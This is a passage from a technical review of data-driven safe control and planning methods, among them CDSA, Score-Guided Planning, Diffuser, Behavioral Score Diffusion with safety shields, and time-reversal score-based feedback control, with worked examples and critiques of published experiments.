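Liu and colleagues also report value at risk, which is the reward at a given percentile of the test episodes, ranked from worst to best. CDSA raises it at almost every percentile, and most at the low ones. This is better evidence than an average because it shows that the bad episodes improved. However, value at risk still measures reward, and an episode may score badly only because it was slow.

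Two smaller experiments do contain hazards. The first, Risky PointMass, comes from *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021). A point moves through a unit square towards a goal near one corner, covering at most 0.1 along each axis per step. A risky disc of radius 0.3 covers the middle, and every step inside it has a 10% chance of a 50-point penalty. A point that starts near the opposite corner and goes straight through spends about four steps in the disc, so it has roughly a two-in-three chance of avoiding any penalty. An unsafe run can therefore still earn a high reward.

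Liu and colleagues corrected a shortest-path planner and a policy from conservative Q-learning (CQL), another offline method. Their drawings show the uncorrected routes crossing the disc and the corrected ones going around it, but Liu and colleagues report no counts. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues counted the steps spent inside the disc. Over 100 test runs, a CQL policy spent 93.4 steps there, averaged over five training runs, and the risk-averse version of their method, CODAC, spent none.

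The two teams used different data, which matters more than the missing counts. Ma and colleagues recorded an agent that ignored risk, but CODAC could still learn to avoid the disc because the data included the penalties. CDSA's data came from a CODAC agent that had presumably already learned to go round the disc. CDSA doesn't use rewards, so it can avoid the disc only where the recorded trajectories avoid it. On Ma and colleagues' data, its gradient might well have pulled the point towards routes that cross the disc.

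The task is also an easy test of the inverse model. The point can move in any direction and stays still when the action is zero, so the action that produces a small change of position is essentially the change itself. Translating a desired change of position into an action is harder for a car, because it can't slide sideways.

In the second experiment, an agent travels across a map from a start to a target. Rivers, mountains and ice carry a small chance of an accident with a large penalty. Liu and colleagues trained CDSA on trajectories that avoid these areas, then used it to correct the actions of a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a trial-and-error learning method. Most of the uncorrected routes pass through risky areas, but none of the corrected routes do.

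They then tested two variants of the task. In one, the agent first has to collect goods, and in the other, it can fly from an airport to a place near the target. They used new policies but kept the three CDSA networks from the original task without retraining them. The corrected agent again avoided every risky area.

This kind of reuse is the best argument for keeping the correction separate from the policy. The learned gradient doesn't depend on the goal, so it remains valid when the goal changes. The hazards didn't move in this experiment, though. If a landslide blocked a road used in the recordings, the gradient would still point towards that road. And because the recorded trajectories avoid every hazard, the unfamiliar areas of this map are nearly the same as the dangerous ones. The gradient would push the agent away from a safe meadow that no recorded trajectory crossed, just as it would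 from a river. As with Risky PointMass, the evidence is plots of routes, without a count of violations.

### The correction can be outvoted

CDSA adds its corrections to the proposed action, so the policy can outweigh them. Take the log of speeds from the previous section, with mean 10 m/s, standard deviation 2 m/s and score −(x − 10)/4. Let the action be the change in speed per step, and let the new policy always ask for 1 m/s more. With the second correction alone and a perfect inverse model, the executed change is

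1 − K₂(x − 10)/4

The car stops accelerating at x = 10 + 4/K₂, which is 14 m/s (two standard deviations above the mean) when K₂ = 1 and 50 m/s when K₂ = 0.1. Raising K₂ lowers this speed, but above K₂ = 8 each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the speed swings more and more widely. The safe range for K₂ depends on how hard the policy pushes, which can't be learned from the data.

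Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are hard to set but say that using the same value for both often works well. They did this in 15 of their 30 settings. They leave automatic adjustment to future work. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) had already used weights that change with the state, so that the correction fades in familiar states and dominates in unfamiliar ones. These weights require an estimate of the density itself as well as its gradient.

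Partial corrections are a particular problem when safety requires a complete change of action. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the wall is exactly that far away and the policy's action plus the correction equals half of full braking, the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s. A safety filter built on a control-invariant set would have applied full braking at that point. CDSA has no threshold at which the correction must override the policy's action, and Liu and colleagues don't prove anything about where the system will end up.

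CDSA also does not look beyond the next state. Liu and colleagues note that the correction raises the probability of the current state and action without considering future situations. To address this, they feed the corrected action back into the networks several times, although their pseudocode applies the correction once. Repeating the correction makes the action more typical of the current state, but it does not check what will be possible two steps later. Liu and colleagues compare CDSA with Lyapunov density models, which account for later states but need a dynamics model for planning.

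The method also needs continuous actions, such as a steering angle. If a controller chooses from a discrete set of options, it can't adjust its choice slightly, so the action gradient has no meaning.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of CDSA or a method that builds directly on it. The most similar later methods make the correction during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to return from unfamiliar states to familiar states of high value. This addresses a weakness in CDSA, whose gradient ranks states by how common they are and so favors poor states when the log has many poor runs and few good ones. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025) is closer to CDSA's aim and trains the policy to prefer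 actions whose outcomes lie where the data are denser.

Changes to training can also produce larger gains than CDSA's on similar benchmarks. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) adds a component to IQL's training that raises its total from 692.4 to 756.9 across the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for the same three robots, or about 7 points per dataset. In its own tests, CDSA raised IQL's score by an average of 2.6 points on the six medium and medium-expert datasets. The two sets of data only partly overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CDSA gives up some performance for its convenience.

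Other teams also correct actions at run time but use a different gradient. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) follows the gradient of a learned cost in a polymerisation reactor control task. The correction made an unusable imitation policy competitive with the upper half of the controllers in the training data, but it improved an already good IQL policy much less. CDSA also helped the weaker method more, with a total gain over all 15 D4RL datasets of 12.7% for IQL and 5.2% for the stronger POR.

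*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the question of whether to correct an action before it is finished. Its method uses the gradient of a learned value to guide the intermediate steps of policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise. Over 20 tasks with ten training runs each, it did better than every earlier run-time method in the comparison, including one that takes gradient steps on the finished action. The result doesn't directly apply to CDSA, which was not in the comparison and uses a gradient that increases familiarity rather than reward.

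## Planning whole trajectories close to the data

CDSA's correction depends only on the current state and the proposed action, so the corrected action may still lead to states unlike those in the data a few steps later. A planner can avoid this because it chooses a whole sequence of actions before the machine moves. Score-Guided Planning (SGP), from Suh and colleagues, uses the learned score to plan such sequences.

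### One step of Score-Guided Planning

SGP needs a learned dynamics model f_θ, a score network trained on state-action pairs, and a differentiable reward r. It searches for the actions u₁, …, u_T that maximise

Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ) + βσ² Σₜ log p_σ(xₜ, uₜ), with xₜ₊₁ = f_θ(xₜ, uₜ)

The first sum is the reward, the second measures how close the plan stays to the data, and β sets the trade-off between them. The factor σ² cancels the 1/σ² in the score, so the pull towards the data at each step is β times the displacement from the planned pair to the weighted average of the recorded pairs.

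The planner adjusts only the actions. In each iteration it runs the current actions through the dynamics model to get the states, then evaluates the score network at every state-action pair. The network's output has a part for the state, s_x, and a part for the action, s_u. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second term with respect to the action uⱼ is

βσ² [ s_u(xⱼ, uⱼ) + Σₜ₍ₜ>ⱼ₎ (∂xₜ/∂uⱼ)ᵀ s_x(xₜ, uₜ) ]

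The log-density itself doesn't appear, so we don't need to compute it. The sum runs over all later states because an action affects all of them.

This example uses the earlier log of car speeds, with mean 10 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, and treats its bell curve as the noisy density. The action is the change in speed per step, the reward is one point per m/s at each step, and βσ² is 4. For simplicity, the example omits the action's own score. The current plan holds 12 m/s for three steps. The score at 12 m/s is −0.5, so the gradient with respect to the speed at each step is 1 from the reward and −2 from the penalty, or −1 in total. The first action affects all three speeds, the second affects two and the third affects one, so their gradients are −3, −2 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, the new plan changes the three actions by −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 m/s, which gives speeds of 11.7, 11.5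 and 11.4 m/s. Further iterations bring all three speeds to 11 m/s, where the reward and penalty gradients balance.

The plan settles at 11 m/s rather than 10 because the data term penalizes distance from the data but doesn't forbid it. If βσ² were 0.1, the best speed would be 50 m/s, the same speed the car settled at under CDSA with a coefficient of 0.1.

SGP also lowers the noise level σ during the optimisation. It runs Adam, a standard gradient method, for a fixed number of iterations at one noise level, then continues from the resulting plan at the next lower level. For the simulated robots and the box-pushing task, Suh and colleagues used ten levels from 0.2 down to 0.01, with five iterations at each.

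### Disagreement between models as a rival penalty

The main alternative to the data term penalizes disagreement within an ensemble, a group of dynamics models trained on the same data. This penalty had local minima in one dimension, and they seem to matter on the cart-pole too. With an ensemble of six models, Adam found a worse plan than the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws random plans, keeps the best and draws new ones around them. Gradient methods usually do better when there are many variables, so Suh and colleagues take this as a sign that Adam got stuck in local minima.

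The models in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. In another test, a point in a plane moves by exactly the commanded amount, except inside a circular pit, where it can't move at all. The data contain nothing from inside the pit. Every model in the ensemble learned the rule that holds outside and predicted the same motion inside, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The planner sent the point into the pit, where it stayed. With SGP, the point went round the pit and reached the goal.

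If the gap in the data had been ordinary ground, the ensemble's shortcut would have worked and SGP's detour would have been unnecessary. SGP discourages extrapolation by design, which Suh and colleagues list as a limitation. They argue that it is also a strength when nobody knows what the gap contains.

The method was also sensitive to its settings in the pit example. Values of β around 0.01 to 1 worked. With a much larger β the point made no progress towards the goal, and with a much smaller one it drove into the pit. When σ was too large, the score pointed towards the centre of the data, which was the pit, just as the blurred density in the pillar example peaked at the pillar. Suh and colleagues recommend testing a score network before planning with it, by following its gradient and checking that the points end up at the data.

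### How well the plans carry over to the real system

On the cart-pole, SGP planned a 60-step swing-up that stayed inside the region covered by the data and succeeded on the true system. SGP also converged faster than the alternatives and reached a lower true cost. The comparison with CEM favors SGP, though, because CEM drew only ten plans per round, which is very few for 60 variables.

Moving the dot with 32 × 32 images as actions is harder, because a plan has 15,360 variables.

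| Planner | Cost predicted by the model | Cost on the true system |
|---|---|---|
| SGP | 87.6 | 124.7 |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Ensemble, Adam | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Ensemble, CEM | 2,245 | 2,902 |

The true cost of SGP's plan was about 40% higher than the model predicted, a small gap compared with the unpenalised plan's. The ensemble planners failed in a different way. Even the predicted costs of their plans were high, so the optimisers had not found a good plan under the model.

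The box-pushing task used a real robot and only about 100 demonstrations, which yielded 750 transitions. Without the data term, the model predicted that the motion-capture markers would move apart, as if the box had changed shape. With it, the predicted markers kept roughly their true spacing. Across three goals, with five trials each, the average final cost was between 7.7 and 9.1 with the data term and between 36 and 61 without it. Plain imitation can't switch between goals in this way because it has no reward to change.

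The results on the D4RL benchmark are mixed. The medium datasets come from a partly trained policy, and the medium-expert datasets also include expert runs. MOPO, an earlier method, trains a policy with an ensemble penalty.

| Dataset | Imitation | MOPO | SGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.6 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 52.9 | 28.0 | 60.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 75.3 | 17.8 | 36.2 |
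| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 55.2 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.5 | 23.7 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.5 | 44.6 | 103.0 |
| Average | 64.3 | 36.6 | 69.5 |

SGP scored 109.2 on hopper medium-expert, the best of any method in the comparison. On walker2d-medium, it scored less than half as much as a policy that copies the recorded actions. Suh and colleagues don't explain this failure. SGP planned only five steps ahead on these tasks, which may be too few to detect a coming fall, but the same horizon was enough on walker2d medium-expert. They also chose β separately for each robot, between 0.001 and 0.1, which raises the same doubt as CDSA's hand-set coefficients.

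These experiments show that a plan close to the data tends to work as predicted. Kang and colleagues distinguish this kind of reliability from physical safety, and none of the experiments measured the number of safety violations.

SGP is also slow. Suh and colleagues report that each planning iteration takes 1 to 2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 to 40 metres.

### Diffuser: sampling a plan

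SGP keeps the dynamics model and the optimiser separate, so the optimiser can still exploit the model's errors wherever the data term is too weak. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) had already tried to remove that separation in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Their planner, Diffuser, treats a whole trajectory as a single data point, an array in which each column holds the state and action at one time step. A network learns the score of these arrays by denoising score matching.

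To make a plan, Diffuser fills an array with random numbers and removes the noise over many rounds. In each round, the network removes a little noise from every column, and the program shifts the result in the direction that raises a learned estimate of the total reward, adds fresh noise, and overwrites the first state with the machine's actual state. After the last round, the machine executes the first action and Diffuser plans again. If the task is to reach a particular place, the program can overwrite the last state as well and skip the reward step. The network then fills in the path between the first and last states, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture.

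There is no step-by-step rollout in this procedure. The recorded trajectories all obey the true dynamics, so the network learns which columns can follow each other. Suh and colleagues describe the connection to SGP by considering a recorded transition with Gaussian noise on the next state:

log p_σ(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ) = −‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)‖²/(2σ²) + constant

Raising the log-density of a trajectory therefore reduces its violations of the dynamics but doesn't rule them out, so a finished plan may contain a step that the machine can't make. This approach does make long plans easier to optimise, because the effect of an early action no longer has to pass through dozens of model predictions.

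The two objectives also treat rare states differently. SGP's objective includes the log-density of every state in the plan, which pulls the plan towards common states. Diffuser's objective depends on how likely each step is given the previous one, so a plan from a rare starting state will tend to continue as the demonstrator did from there, whether or not that leads back to common states.

Diffuser did best on long routes through simulated mazes, where the only reward is at the goal. It averaged 119.5 over three mazes, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert, against 47.0 for IQL. When the goal changed in every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while a version of IQL adapted to multiple goals scored 16.9. On the six D4RL datasets in the table above, Diffuser averaged 82.6, against 69.5 for SGP. When Janner and colleagues used it as an ordinary dynamics model inside a conventional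 planner, it did no better than random. Diffuser's success therefore seems to come from sampling whole plans rather than from better predictions.

Both planners can join pieces of different recordings. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on straight paths that cross, and it produced a V-shaped path that followed one line to the crossing and left along the other. Suh and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment with SGP. Joining recordings makes a log more useful, but the plan has the least data to support it at the joint. Two roads that cross on a map don't cross in a car's state space, because the cars on them have different headings, and the log may contain no turn from one road to the other.

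Generating each plan from pure noise is slow, so Janner and colleagues also start from the previous plan with a little noise added. On one walker2d dataset, this gave nearly the same performance with a tenth of the usual rounds. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) develops the approach for robot locomotion. It also projects the plan onto explicit constraints in every round, then picks the highest-reward plan from several samples. The designer has to specify those constraints because the learned score doesn't contain them.

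### Behavioral Score Diffusion: a library in place of a network

*Behavioral Score Diffusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner, BSD, that requires no training. BSD keeps a library of 1,000 trajectories for each vehicle and computes what it needs from them during planning. Trajectory j consists of a control sequence uⱼ, the states it produced and a reward, which BSD rescales to r̃ⱼ.

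BSD starts from a random control sequence Y and gives each stored trajectory a weight proportional to

exp( −‖Y − uⱼ‖²/(2b²) − ‖x_start − xⱼ,start‖²/(2νₓ²) − ‖xⱼ,end − x_goal‖²/(2ν_g²) + η r̃ⱼ )

The first term is the kernel from the exact score of a noisy dataset, applied to whole control sequences. Its bandwidth b determines how similar to Y a stored sequence must be to count. The other terms favour trajectories that started near the vehicle's current state, ended near its goal and earned a high reward.

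BSD then draws 20,000 candidates from the library according to these weights. A safety shield checks the recorded states of each candidate and changes any that are unsafe. BSD computes a reward from the resulting states and averages the control sequences, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It adds noise to the average and repeats the process at a lower noise level, for 100 levels in all. The last average is the plan. The library holds only 1,000 trajectories and every candidate is a copy of one of them, so a new plan can arise only from averaging.

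Li and colleagues tested BSD on four simulated vehicles in a car park, with 50 trials each. They compared it with a diffusion planner that uses the exact dynamics and with a method that retrieves the nearest stored trajectory. The BSD figures use a fixed bandwidth.

| Vehicle (numbers in its state) | Reward: exact model | Reward: BSD | Reward: nearest | Trials without a violation: exact model / BSD / nearest |
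|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-like vehicle (3) | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.02 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Tractor-trailer (4) | 5.73 | 5.74 | 4.52 | 96% / 96% / 96% |
| Tractor with an extra trailer joint (5) | 5.48 | 5.48 | 4.27 | 90% / 90% / 90% |
| Tractor-trailer with acceleration (6) | 5.38 | 5.01 | 3.08 | 90% / 86% / 92% |

BSD matched the reward of planning with the exact model on three vehicles and earned about 7% less on the fourth. But the exact-model planner also produced the library, and Li and colleagues kept only its runs with a positive reward. BSD was therefore recombining good solutions from the planner it was compared against. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a truly model-free test would use data from human operators, which would probably be less uniform. Planning with BSD took 2.6 to 6.9 seconds, 1.5 to 3.8 times as long as with the exact model.

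The theory gives little support for these results. Li and colleagues prove that the kernel average converges to the right answer as the library grows and the bandwidth shrinks, but in their experiments, shrinking the bandwidth lowered the reward because too few trajectories contributed to each average. Their bound on the squared error falls as N^(−4/(d + 4)) for N trajectories, where d is about 130 in the parking task, so halving this bound would take about 12 billion times as much data. They suggest that BSD works anyway because real trajectories vary along far fewer dimensions. That is plausible, but their proof assumes a density above some positive minimum throughout the operating region, which isn't true of data on a lower-dimensional surface.

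### What the shield has to know

Li and colleagues also prove that BSD inherits the safety of its shield, yet up to 14% of its trials contain a violation. The proof guarantees that the shield outputs only safe states, whatever states it receives, but not that the vehicle will pass through those safe states.

BSD's shield comes from Safe MPD, a planner designed for vehicles with known dynamics and introduced in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025). For each planned action, the original shield computes the next state and simulates a backup policy from there, such as full braking. It accepts the action only if the backup would bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Otherwise it replaces the rest of the plan with the backup. Safe MPD had no violations in 300 simulated parking trials. With a penalty for unsafe states instead of the shield, the same planner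 violated a constraint in 36% of trials with a tractor-trailer and 19% with an accelerating one. SGP's data term is also a penalty, so a good average score doesn't mean it will prevent every violation.

The shield that Li and colleagues describe is much simpler. If a state in the sequence is unsafe, BSD replaces it with the previous safe one. A car 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s passes this check because it hasn't hit anything. When the next states reach the wall, the shield holds the car at its last free position, where a real car at that speed couldn't stop. The shield also doesn't change the controls, so the sequence that drove into the wall still enters the average. Its reward may be lower because the modified states show the car stopping short, but this again only discourages the collision and doesn't exclude it.

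Averaging can also turn safe plans into an unsafe one, so Safe MPD applies its shield to the final plan as well as to the candidates. BSD's published algorithm returns the final average without checking it. Suppose the library contains two runs in which a car turned 60°, once to the left and once to the right, and then drove 10 m. Each run ended 5 m ahead of the start and 8.7 m to the side. If both runs get equal weight, the average control is to drive straight ahead for 10 m. BSD predicts the result by averaging the recorded end states, which gives a point only 5 m ahead. If there is a wall 8 m ahead, the predicted end state is 3 m short of it, but the car crashes. Both recordings are exact, and recording the same two manoeuvres more often wouldn't reduce the error.

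Li and colleagues attribute the lower safety rate on the six-dimensional vehicle to imprecise kernel estimates. Imprecise estimates can't explain the other violations, because the exact-model planner failed in 10% of trials on the same vehicle. On the other three vehicles, all the methods had identical rates. Every method started from the same random positions, so a few of those positions may have caused every method to fail. In any case, the rates are weak evidence about how accurate BSD's predictions are.

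Even a perfect prediction is useful only if the shield can recognise an unsafe state. For this, BSD needs the obstacle positions, the vehicle's outline and the largest permitted angle between tractor and trailer, none of which come from the trajectory data. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that planners with this kind of shield generally need a representation of the safe states. Li and colleagues claim that BSD could also use the shield from *DualShield* (2026) without modification, but that shield limits how fast a value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability may fall as the vehicle moves. Both the value function and its rate of change depend on the dynamics, which BSD was supposed to do without.

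The error in a predicted state must be smaller than the vehicle's distance to the nearest obstacle. BSD has a safety margin for collisions between time steps but none for errors in the kernel estimate. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) set a margin for prediction errors in vehicles that plan from camera images. They took 1,000 recorded trajectories not used to train the model, scaled the prediction errors to make different quantities and time steps comparable, and found the largest error in each trajectory. They then chose a margin that covered about 95% of these largest errors, a procedure called conformal prediction. The shield accepts a plan only if every state within the margin of the predicted path is safe, and it checks the final plan too.

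In 288 simulated parking trials, this system had no violations. Without the margin, violations occurred in two of the three settings, and the success rate with the tractor-trailer fell from 82.3% to 72.9%. The margin covers only errors in predicted motion. A second network finds the obstacles in the image, and the guarantee assumes that this network misses none of the unsafe area.

The guarantee also requires the executed plan to resemble the calibration trajectories statistically. Those trajectories contain recorded actions, but the planner chooses its actions from hundreds of candidates and may favour ones that look safe because of errors. Calibrating BSD on its library would have the same weakness. The margin would reflect errors on the stored control sequences, but the vehicle executes an average of those sequences, and the outcome of that average was never recorded.

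## Steering when some directions cannot be driven

A planner that looks several steps ahead can move a car further to the left by having it pull forward and turn. A controller that follows the learned gradient directly does not plan ahead, and on many machines the gradient points in a direction that no action can produce.

### A gradient the controls cannot follow

A 1 kg mass slides on a frictionless track. Its state is its position q and velocity v, and its action is a force u:

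dq/dt = v, dv/dt = u

With the state x made up of position and velocity v, the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u. The drift f is (v, 0), and the control channel g is (0, 1) because the force u changes only the velocity. Suppose the mass is at rest to the right of the recorded states, and the score there is (−1, 0), which points left. The score's component along the control channel is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 0, so a controller that follows the score applies no force and the mass stays still. CDSA's inverse dynamics model would not help, since no single force moves the mass without changing its velocity. A controller could easily return the mass to the recorded states by pushing it left and then braking.

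The same thing happens to a unicycle, a model vehicle that can drive forwards and backwards and turn, but can't slide sideways. Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning*, placed a simulated unicycle two units from a target, facing at right angles to it, and had it climb a density that peaks at the target. The unicycle never moved. Adding random noise to the commands got it moving, but at a noise strength of 1 its position kept varying around the target with a standard deviation of 0.32 along each axis. Less noise reduces this variation but makes the vehicle take longer to turn to a useful heading.

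A better-designed density would not fully solve the problem. Roger Brockett proved that no continuous control law that depends only on the current state can make a vehicle of this kind settle at a chosen position and heading. A continuous law must also depend on something else, such as time.

### Playing the noise backwards

Time-reversal control adds noise in a simulation rather than to the machine itself. The designer starts many simulated copies of the machine at the target, drives them with random commands, and learns the score of their distribution at each moment as they spread out. The machine then uses these scores in reverse order.

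The derivation is shortest for a driftless system, one that stands still when its commands are zero:

dx/dt = Σᵢ uᵢ gᵢ(x)

Replace each command uᵢ with white noise, a fresh random value at every instant, scaled by √2. If the control directions gᵢ have zero divergence, as the unicycle's do, the density ρₜ of the copies obeys

∂ρₜ/∂t = Σᵢ ∇·( gᵢ (gᵢ·∇ρₜ) )

This is a diffusion equation in which the density spreads only along the control directions. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇ log ρ, the right side equals

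Σᵢ ∇·( ρₜ gᵢ (gᵢ·∇ log ρₜ) )

Now consider copies without noise that move with some velocity w(x). Their density changes at the rate −∇·(ρₜ w). The two rates agree if w = −Σᵢ (gᵢ·∇ log ρₜ) gᵢ. Copies with this velocity produce the same densities as the noisy ones, although the individual paths look quite different. Motion without noise is also reversible by a change of sign. For a run of length T this gives the feedback law

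uᵢ(t, x) = gᵢ(x)·∇ log ρ_{T−t}(x)

If the machine's starting states have density ρ_T, its states at time t have density ρ_{T−t} and approach the target as t nears T.

The control law still uses only the component of the score along each control direction, which was zero in the examples above. But here the density spread out through the controls, so its shape reflects which manoeuvres connect a state to the target.

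### What drift changes

Playing a run backwards also reverses the drift, so the noising run has to use −f for f to have the right sign when the run is reversed. The formula for the law stays the same.

For the mass, reversed drift means that a positive velocity carries a simulated copy to the left. The copies that end up on the right have mostly had negative velocities, so on that side of the target the density leans towards states that move left. Because the system is linear, the density is Gaussian and the score has an explicit formula. With the target at rest at q = 0 and τ = T − t seconds left, Elamvazhuthi's general formula works out to

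u = −3q/τ² − 2v/τ

At rest 1 m to the right with one second left, the score is (−6, −3), and the controller pushes left with 3 N.

Elamvazhuthi shows that for linear systems this is exactly half the force that the minimum-energy controller would apply in the same state. Because the time-reversal law starts with less force, it must apply more later. From 1 m away, the minimum-energy controller never applies more than 6 N. The time-reversal law reaches 15.7 N with about 0.05 s left, and after that its force swings back and forth without limit. The derivation does not account for the strength of a real motor.

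Drift also limits the choice of starting states. In a driftless system, the designer can adjust the noising run so that it settles to any smooth positive density, such as a uniform one, and then start the machine from there. This is not generally possible with drift. The machine can still be steered to a single target point if the density of starting states is nowhere more than a fixed multiple of ρ_T. To reach a whole target distribution with a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the noising run, whose drift is −Ax, has to settle to a fixed Gaussian. The uncontrolled machine must therefore move away from its equilibrium in every direction, which the mass on the track does not do.

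### Two algorithms and their guarantees

*Score Matching Diffusion Based Feedback Control and Planning of Nonlinear Systems* (Elamvazhuthi, Gadginmath and Pasqualetti, 2025) gives two algorithms. The first, density matching, spreads the simulated copies with ordinary noise in every direction, including those the machine can't drive. It then trains a network to choose actions so that the density of the controlled machine follows the recorded densities in reverse. Each training step requires simulating the machine under the current network. The second algorithm is the law derived above, which has noise only in the control channels and is trained by regression.

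The team first tried Hyvärinen's objective for the regression but got degenerate results, so they used a kernel density estimate of the score, the kind of estimate that score matching is meant to avoid. Elamvazhuthi's later notes describe an alternative in which a network learns to predict the random command that acted just before a simulated copy arrived at x. The average of that command equals the feedback law up to sign and scale. Denoising score matching uses the same principle. The notes report considerably faster training with similar behaviour, but give no figures. The time step matters because each target has a variance of 1/(2h) for a step of length h. At h = 0.01 the variance is 50, and the network has to average out this noise.

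Elamvazhuthi and colleagues also prove when a law without noise can reproduce the reversed densities. For driftless systems they require three things:

- The control directions, together with the directions that come from alternating between them, span the whole state space. The unicycle passes, because driving forward, turning, reversing and turning back shifts it sideways.
- The system stays in a bounded region with a smooth boundary, and from each boundary point some drivable path leaves at an angle to the boundary.
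- The density to which the noise settles is smooth and positive everywhere.

Trajectories then exist that obey the law, have exactly the reversed densities, and end in the target set with probability one. For linear systems, the result holds only up to a moment just before T, and the probability of being farther than any given distance from the target shrinks to zero as that moment approaches T. The paper states the linear condition as stability of A, but the noising run has drift −Ax, so the condition should be stability of −A, as in the notes.

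These results apply to a distribution of starting states, and the method can fail from a single start. For example, a unicycle in open space never moves if it starts directly beside its target with the same heading. For every noising run that ends slightly ahead of this state, a mirror-image run ends equally far behind it, and the same holds for headings turned slightly left or right. Both components of the score along the controls are therefore zero at every moment. Almost every neighbouring start reaches the target, so a small disturbance would probably get the vehicle moving. Elamvazhuthi acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover a single prescribed start and calls the method a heuristic in that case.

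For safety, the restriction to driftless systems matters more. Simulated copies that bounce off obstacles leave zero density inside the obstacles, so a machine that follows the exact reversed densities also stays out. But a driftless machine can stop at any moment by setting its commands to zero, so it can never be in the position of the car that is 10 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s. The theorem for linear systems allows momentum but assumes unlimited space with no obstacles, so neither result covers a machine that has momentum and must avoid obstacles.

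### How the laws performed

All the tests were simulations. The five-dimensional system was driftless and had only two commands:

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₂u₁, dx₄/dt = x₃u₁, dx₅/dt = x₄u₁

Elamvazhuthi and colleagues drew 2,000 starting states from a cube with side length 8 and steered them towards a Gaussian around the origin. The score-based law gathered the states more tightly than density matching did, and density matching deviated more from the reference densities midway through the run.

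In the obstacle test, unicycles had ten seconds to gather around the origin among circular obstacles. During the noising run, a copy whose next step would enter an obstacle went back to its previous state. The trained controller steered the vehicles through the gaps. Their final mean and covariance were close to the intended values, but their distribution didn't match the target density exactly. The team suspects that a weakness of the score-matching loss caused the mismatch, which is odd because they used density matching here. They show the vehicles' positions at several times but don't count collisions.

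The four-dimensional linear system had two positions and two velocities, and the controller had to steer each starting point to one of two targets. It did so for every starting point shown. The controller used the explicit formula for the score instead of a network, so the experiment tests the control law but not whether the score can be learned. The published equations for the system disagree with the published matrices. With the matrices as printed, the simulated positions spread without limit, so the Gaussian that the team says it drew the starting points from does not exist. Elamvazhuthi's notes repeat the two-target demonstration on a system that does meet the condition.

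### Keeping the noise on

Mei, Taghvaei and Pakniyat (2025), in *A Time-Reversal Control Synthesis for Steering the State of Stochastic Systems*, treat machines with noisy control channels. They too simulate backwards from the target and use the score as feedback, but the noise continues while the machine runs. This guarantees that a machine started from a single state reaches the target point with probability one, provided the backward runs have positive density at that state. The noise would push the unicycle in the example above off its line of symmetry.

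The exact control law again requires unlimited force at the end. To avoid that, Mei and colleagues start the backward runs from a small Gaussian of width σ around the target and accept some error. In one of their tests, a point moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2) in one unit of time with noise of strength 0.3. For σ = 0.1, their analysis implies a root-mean-square miss of about 0.31. The printed error formula lacks a factor of σ² that follows from its proof. Most of the miss arises because the backward runs spread around the target and seldom get near the start. Adding a planned command that carries the runs towards the start cuts the miss to about 0.13. The team also swung a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright, using a control law learned from 1,000 backward runs.

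### Simulated trajectories instead of logs

All of these laws need trajectories that a log doesn't contain. A driver chooses actions for a purpose, so the density of recorded states doesn't follow the diffusion equation used in the derivation. The noising run needs random commands, and if the system has drift, the dynamics must also run backwards. Generating these trajectories therefore requires knowing f and g or having a simulator.

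An engineer could simulate with a dynamics model fitted to the log, but the random commands would take the simulated copies far from the recorded states, where such a model is unreliable. The log might be more useful as a source of target states. If the noising run began at recorded safe states, the resulting control law would return the machine to those states using manoeuvres it can carry out, though the route back would avoid only the hazards that someone had put into the simulation. None of the tests used this approach.

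### Designing the density by hand

If the obstacles are known, the designer can write down a density instead of learning one. Moyalan, Narayanan and Vaidya (2024), in *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence*, use

ρ(x) = Ψ(x) / D(x)^α

where D measures the squared distance to the target and α > 0 sets how sharply the density peaks there. Ψ is zero inside obstacles and rises smoothly to one at the edge of a surrounding zone. They then look for a feedback law k that satisfies

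∇·[ (f + gk) ρ ] ≥ 0

almost everywhere outside a small neighbourhood of the target, with a strictly positive value on the set of starting states. The left side is the rate at which new trajectories would have to start at x to keep the density steady at ρ. A negative value would mean that trajectories disappear there. If the condition holds, trajectories can end only at the target, and none pass through the obstacles, where ρ is zero.

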